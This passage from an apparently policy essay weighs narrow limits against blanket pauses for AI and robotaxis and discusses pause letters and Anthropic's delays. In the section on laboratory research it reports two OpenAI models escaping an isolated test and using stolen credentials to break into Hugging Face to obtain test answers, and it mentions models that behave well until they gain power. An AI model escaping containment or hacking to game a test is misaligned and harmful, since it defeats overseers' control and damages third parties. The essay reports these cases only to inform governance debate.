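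5. Will the activity move elsewhere? This can defeat a pause as well as a limit.
6. Does the harm arise in deployment at all?

The first question has a simple arithmetic behind it. Let *H* be the share of the harm inside the boundary and *U* the share of the system's use there. A limit removes *H* of the harm and costs *U* of the use, whereas a pause removes all of both. Leaving displacement aside, the limit prevents more harm for each unit of lost use whenever

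*H* > *U*.

That ratio is a good guide for ordinary harms but a poor one for catastrophes, because a limit that removes 90% of the risk of catastrophe may still leave more risk than anyone should accept.

| | Robotaxis near school buses | Chatbots during an exam | Model that finds software flaws | AI research inside a laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm inside a boundary | Yes, the school run | Yes, the exam sessions | Partly, by user and purpose | Hardly, since the effects can spread anywhere |
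| Boundary observable | Hours yes, each bus less easily | Yes | Users yes, purposes poorly | Only from inside the company |
| Harm reversible | Not if a car hits a child | Mostly | Partly | Perhaps not |
| Limited use reveals danger | Yes, if someone is watching | To some extent | Yes, for many flaws | For some dangers, perhaps not the worst |
| Activity moves elsewhere | To human drivers | To other chatbots | To rival models, within months | To other laboratories and countries |
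| Harm arises in deployment | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Largely not |

### Robotaxis near school buses

The suspected fault in Waymo's cars is narrow. As Coglianese describes it, a car may slow or stop for a school bus and then pass it while the red lights are flashing or the stop arm is out. Nearly all encounters with school buses happen when children are travelling to or from school, so *H* is close to 100% for the hours that Austin's schools asked Waymo to avoid. Those hours make up about 17% of the year, so if *U* is measured by hours, *H*/*U* is almost six. If *U* is measured by trips, it is larger because those hours are busy, but even if they held a third of all trips, the ratio would be about three.

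Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. But a child's death would be irreversible, which is a reason to restrict the cars throughout school-bus hours rather than only near individual buses. That risk doesn't justify taking the cars off the road at midnight. St-Pierre reports that the federal inquiry covers nearly three quarters of Waymo's vehicles, so pausing all of them would have ended most of the service even at hours when no school bus was out.

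Choosing when to end the limit would have needed as much care as choosing its hours. Most of the incidents that federal regulators counted came after Waymo said it had fixed the software, so a limit that ended with that announcement would have ended too early.

A narrow limit would also be the wrong choice if investigators found a broader cause. Waymo's cars have driven into closed work zones too. If both problems came from a general weakness in reading temporary signals, only a small part of the harm would occur during the school run, and regulators would need a much wider restriction.

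### Chatbots during an exam

China's university entrance exam is an even easier case for a narrow limit. Everyone knows the national timetable in advance, so a block can cover just the exam sessions. Missing a few cheats is tolerable, because an exam board that discovers cheating can cancel a result or set a new paper. Switching chatbots off for all of June would prevent no additional cheating and would take them away from candidates who revise with them.

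A candidate with a working phone can get around the block by trying another chatbot, but a longer pause by the same companies would have the same weakness. The block is a better choice than a pause, but that doesn't mean it reduces cheating. Leaving the chatbots alone and searching candidates more carefully might be better still.

### A model that finds software flaws

A scoped restriction suits the Mythos models less well, because the harm depends on who uses the model and why. A defender and an attacker may type the same request. Anthropic can check who its customers are, but it has to infer their purposes.

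Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* argues that restricting release "only buys time" because rivals will develop similar abilities. The value of a restriction therefore depends on how people use that time. If Anthropic had shelved the model while rivals carried on, defenders would have lost their head start, and attackers would have been delayed only slightly, if at all. A pause that covered every developer would be more useful because it would also hold back rivals.

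The head start helps less than it seems to. Just Security points to a lag of weeks to months between a patch's release and its installation, and to schools, hospitals and utilities that run old systems for which no patch exists. Fixing a flaw also does not recover medical records that have already been stolen.

The article calls this kind of limited release "uniquely effective" for cyber risks, because the skill that finds a flaw also helps to repair it. This reasoning does not apply to every dangerous ability. If a model could design a new pathogen, giving it to trusted biologists first would not produce a fix that protects millions of people within weeks, as a software patch can, so the case for withholding the model altogether would be much stronger.

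### AI research inside a laboratory

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build more capable successors, which a company can do without having any customers. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. A law that restricted only the sale of new models would not limit this work, and might even free up computing power for it.

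More immediate harm can also start inside a company. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test, reached the internet and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They were trying to get the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). One of the two was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so limits on customers, hours or places of use would not have applied to it.

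A scoped restriction can apply inside a laboratory, but it has to limit something other than public use. A rule could bar a new model from certain research, cap the computing power available for that research, or require people to approve an agent's access to the internet. Outsiders can check whether the company follows such rules only if someone has access to its systems. A small internal trial may reveal careless behaviour but miss a model that behaves well until it has more power. People who doubt that any internal limit would be enough therefore tend to want a pause that covers training and research as well as release.

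### From the 2023 letter to the 2026 letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter argued that developers should build powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and the risks manageable. No leading developer stopped. In October 2025 a second statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to last not for a fixed period but until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could do it safely. Nobody has defined how much agreement would count as a consensus.

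*Pacing the Frontier*, the letter that employees of the leading AI companies published on 28 July 2026, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI progress. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet. According to the text in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". The signatories wanted an international effort because each company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The letter had 1,224 signatures by the next day. By one count based on LinkedIn figures, the signatories were about 10% of Anthropic's employees but only 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's.

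People could sign for different reasons. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world may soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown "or an indefinite ban on AI development". A colleague who also signed promised to fight any permanent pause and feared a "bureaucratic hell of endless unachievable gates to proceed". Both can want the ability to slow or stop AI development, since they can still disagree about when to use it.

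Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, thought the letter was too weak. If experts disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, he wrote, "it'd be closed immediately". His comparison also illustrates why people who share his view have little interest in scoped restrictions. Opening the bridge only at night would put fewer people on it, but that would hardly matter if its collapse would destroy the whole city.

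### Amodei's plan and Anthropic's delays

Amodei gives three reasons for rejecting a general pause: "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", the benefits of AI are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. Anthropic "would stop" if it ever came to believe they could not. The November 2026 plan has five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators with roughly the access of employees, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and measures to slow the most advanced development.

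For that last part, Amodei is open to a cap on computing power for AI research, but prefers to block models that pass a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. Amodei says this encourages companies to build safer technology, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). A fixed cap doesn't give a company more room if its safety work improves. But an inspector can measure computing power, whereas somebody has to judge whether safety has improved enough. Lifland prefers caps partly because disputes over such judgements seem unavoidable given the present state of risk assessment.

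Anthropic announced three measures of its own, each of which restricts a different activity:

| Measure | What it holds back | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Training delay of at least six weeks, from November to January | Pretraining of the next model, the main and most expensive stage of training | Research with existing models |
| 14-day wait, as an experiment | Use of each new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones | Other uses of the new model |
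| Hold on general release until misuse filters improve | Public access to new frontier models | Training, and some internal use |

News reports sometimes confused these measures. CyberScoop describes the six weeks as a release delay. Anthropic also limited internal use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, according to Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026). The company's shares rose about 7% that morning, so investors evidently did not see the delay as a serious sacrifice.

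Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Both can be right, because a company can lose sales and prestige in six weeks without the underlying research slowing very much. The estimate also doesn't account for the delay's purpose, which was to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts on human intentions and values. If six weeks of work prevented a theft, the delay would be far more valuable than a three-day postponement suggests.

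The waiting period slows research more, but also by less than its name suggests. Suppose a new model would make research 20% faster than the old one. During a 60-day wait, the laboratory does 60 days of work with the old model that would have taken 50 with the new one, so it loses 10 days. Over six generations of models, the delay would be 60 days, or 14 days with a 14-day wait. The 20% is invented, and bigger improvements would lengthen the delay. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's own forecasting model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. In September, Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain "even an extra year or two". On these figures, the proposed waiting period would gain about a third of a year, although Amodei would let an agency lengthen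 the wait.

### Those who want a general halt

The mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he argues that the 14-day wait is like slowing to 85 when "You need to stop the car!" He assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Even if all research stopped during each 14-day wait, the waits would add only 84 days.

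According to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks that AI systems could take over within six to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. This is narrower than a ban on AI because it would leave existing products alone.

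Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would resume work as slowly as possible without letting the United States fall behind. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project's longer plan would delay superintelligence until 2040.

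Much of the disagreement with Amodei is about how much time safety research needs. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as putting the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to 12 months. If a few extra months of safety work are enough, American companies can take them without anybody's agreement. Lifland thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level will take many years, longer than the American lead. If so, either a scoped restriction or a pause within one country would be too short.

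### Resilience instead of delay

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that slowing down "can buy valuable time to shape technology’s impacts". They object when preserving the status quo becomes the goal, and give resistance to self-driving cars as an example. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want society to prepare with many kinds of defence, of which alignment is only one. They consider resilience the most neglected of these and say it "must become central".

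The researchers who doubt that AI progress will suddenly explode rely partly on their own tests, in which expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers by AI agents. METR's estimate supports the opposite view, but the two measure different things, since an agent can double the speed of a laboratory's engineers and still be unable to choose a good research question.

For software flaws, resilience includes faster patching, backups and hospitals that can work for a day without computers. These measures protect people regardless of which company builds the dangerous model and whether it obeys a limit. It is harder to say what would make a society resilient to an AI system that its developers could not control. Kapoor and colleagues have the better argument about harms that spread through ordinary institutions, where people have time to respond. If AI research accelerates as Christiano expects,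 there may not be enough time to build the defences Kapoor and colleagues want.

### Objections to narrow limits

One objection to scoped restrictions is that they make a dangerous system seem normal, because people get used to it, companies build on it, and each month without an incident looks like evidence of safety. This is less of a worry for robotaxis, since faults in a few cars show up on the street and can lead to a suspension, as they did for Cruise. It is a serious worry when small-scale use could not reveal the danger. A regulator can then only guess whether limited use is safe, and a pause is the better choice because it openly acknowledges that uncertainty.

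Companies may also press for wider limits before there is enough evidence to support them. Cruise went from 30 cars at night to round-the-clock service in 14 months, and soon afterwards the California DMV got the company to halve its fleet. Amodei answers that competition can also improve standards, because recruits who choose Anthropic for a responsible practice tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in it. That is plausible for practices that attract staff and require little sacrifice, but less so for giving up a lead of several months. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't. A stronger reply is to write down the condition for expansion before the trial begins and have somebody outside the company decide whether the company has met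 it.

One fear is that a temporary limit will never end. Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that rules for new technologies are "stickier" than people expect and often rest on bad predictions. They cite a 1992 American law on home audio taping, which the personal computer made largely obsolete almost as soon as it passed. An expiry date helps if it applies to the permission rather than the protection, because it then prompts regular review of limits that no longer serve a purpose.

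### Objections to pauses

The most common objection to a pause is that people would evade it. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) think that holding AI back by regulation would generally require lasting global coordination and perhaps control over many scattered actors. They doubt this is feasible, because the rewards for cheating are large and the cost of training keeps falling. This is a strong objection to a long pause but a weaker one to a short pause, since the most advanced training still needs very large numbers of chips that inspectors can look for.

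A blanket pause can be simpler to check than a scoped restriction. If nobody may train a model above a certain size, an inspector can identify a breach without knowing the purpose of the training run. Under a rule that allows safety research but forbids work on capabilities, the inspector has to tell the two apart, even though the same experiment can serve both.

Pauses also delay benefits. Winter and Bullock think that overregulation of nuclear power has probably led to hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution that more reactors would have prevented. Supporters of a pause can reply that a delay postpones most benefits, whereas an irreversible disaster would end them. Suppose AI would bring equal benefits in each of the next 50 years. A one-year pause that shifted the start but not the end would lose 2% of them, so it would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of losing them all by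 more than about two percentage points. That trade would still not help patients who died because the pause delayed a drug. The argument also doesn't apply to robotaxis or exam chatbots, because they don't threaten such a disaster.

A pause may end without anyone having learned anything. In economic models of technology policy, waiting is valuable only if people learn something from it, so a pause should come with a list of work to finish. Anthropic named two aims for its training delay and said it would extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Outsiders would also need to know which results would count as satisfactory.

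Winter and Bullock add that a moratorium on advanced AI has no realistic chance of becoming law soon. They wrote that in April 2026, before the Hugging Face attack and the employees' letter. Political feasibility can change in a few months, so low feasibility is a weak reason not to prepare a pause.

### A halt as the fallback

A regulator can later change its choice between a scoped restriction and a blanket pause. It can permit limited use and specify which result would allow expansion and which would stop the system. If the result falls between the two, the system stays at its present stage.

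Suppose Waymo's cars may drive during the school run only with a test driver at the wheel. The regulator wants to be confident that they illegally pass fewer than one bus in 1,000. It could use these rules:

- **Expand** to driverless service after 3,000 encounters in a row without a violation. This supports a rate below one in 1,000 with about 95% confidence.
- **Halt** driving during the school run if four violations occur within the first 1,000 encounters. If the true rate were exactly one in 1,000, this would happen by chance only about 2% of the time.
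- **Stay** at the present stage in every other case.

A fleet with a true rate of one illegal pass per 10,000 buses would have a 74% chance of expanding at the first attempt, while a fleet with a true rate of one in 200 would have about a 73% chance of triggering the halt within its first 1,000 encounters. A careful regulator might order a halt after a single violation that injured a child, whatever the fleet's rate.

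A halt should cover every system that shares the fault. If one self-driving car has a broken camera, stopping that car is enough. If the fault is in the software, the regulator should stop every car that runs it. If a danger is common to all models above a certain capability, the regulator should stop the whole class, which is a blanket pause. When nobody knows the cause, the regulator should start with the wider halt and narrow it as investigators learn more.

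*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 scheme, would have frontier AI developers pause when their models fail tests for dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom agreed that laboratories should pause development after detecting sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Amodei's capability thresholds work similarly, and Lifland also wants the government to be able to block training and internal use. So people on both sides of the pause debate accept a conditional halt, but they disagree about whether developers have already met the condition.

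OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack shows both the value of such a halt and its weakness when a company runs it alone. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research prototype, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the attack had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI had earlier pledged to pause development if a model reached the "critical" level in its safety policy. Several outside experts believed the prototype may have reached that level, but a week after the disclosure OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had. A threshold for pausing works poorly if the company that would have to pause also decides whether its model has reached it.

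An industry-wide fallback needs an outside body with the authority to order a stop, evaluators who can see internal results, and a way to confirm that rivals have stopped too. It also needs a condition for restarting, or it becomes the series of unachievable gates that the OpenAI employee feared. Winter and Bullock estimate that governments need years to build this kind of capacity. They oppose a moratorium and Lifland wants a pause now, but both positions need people who can recognise a dangerous result and act on it.
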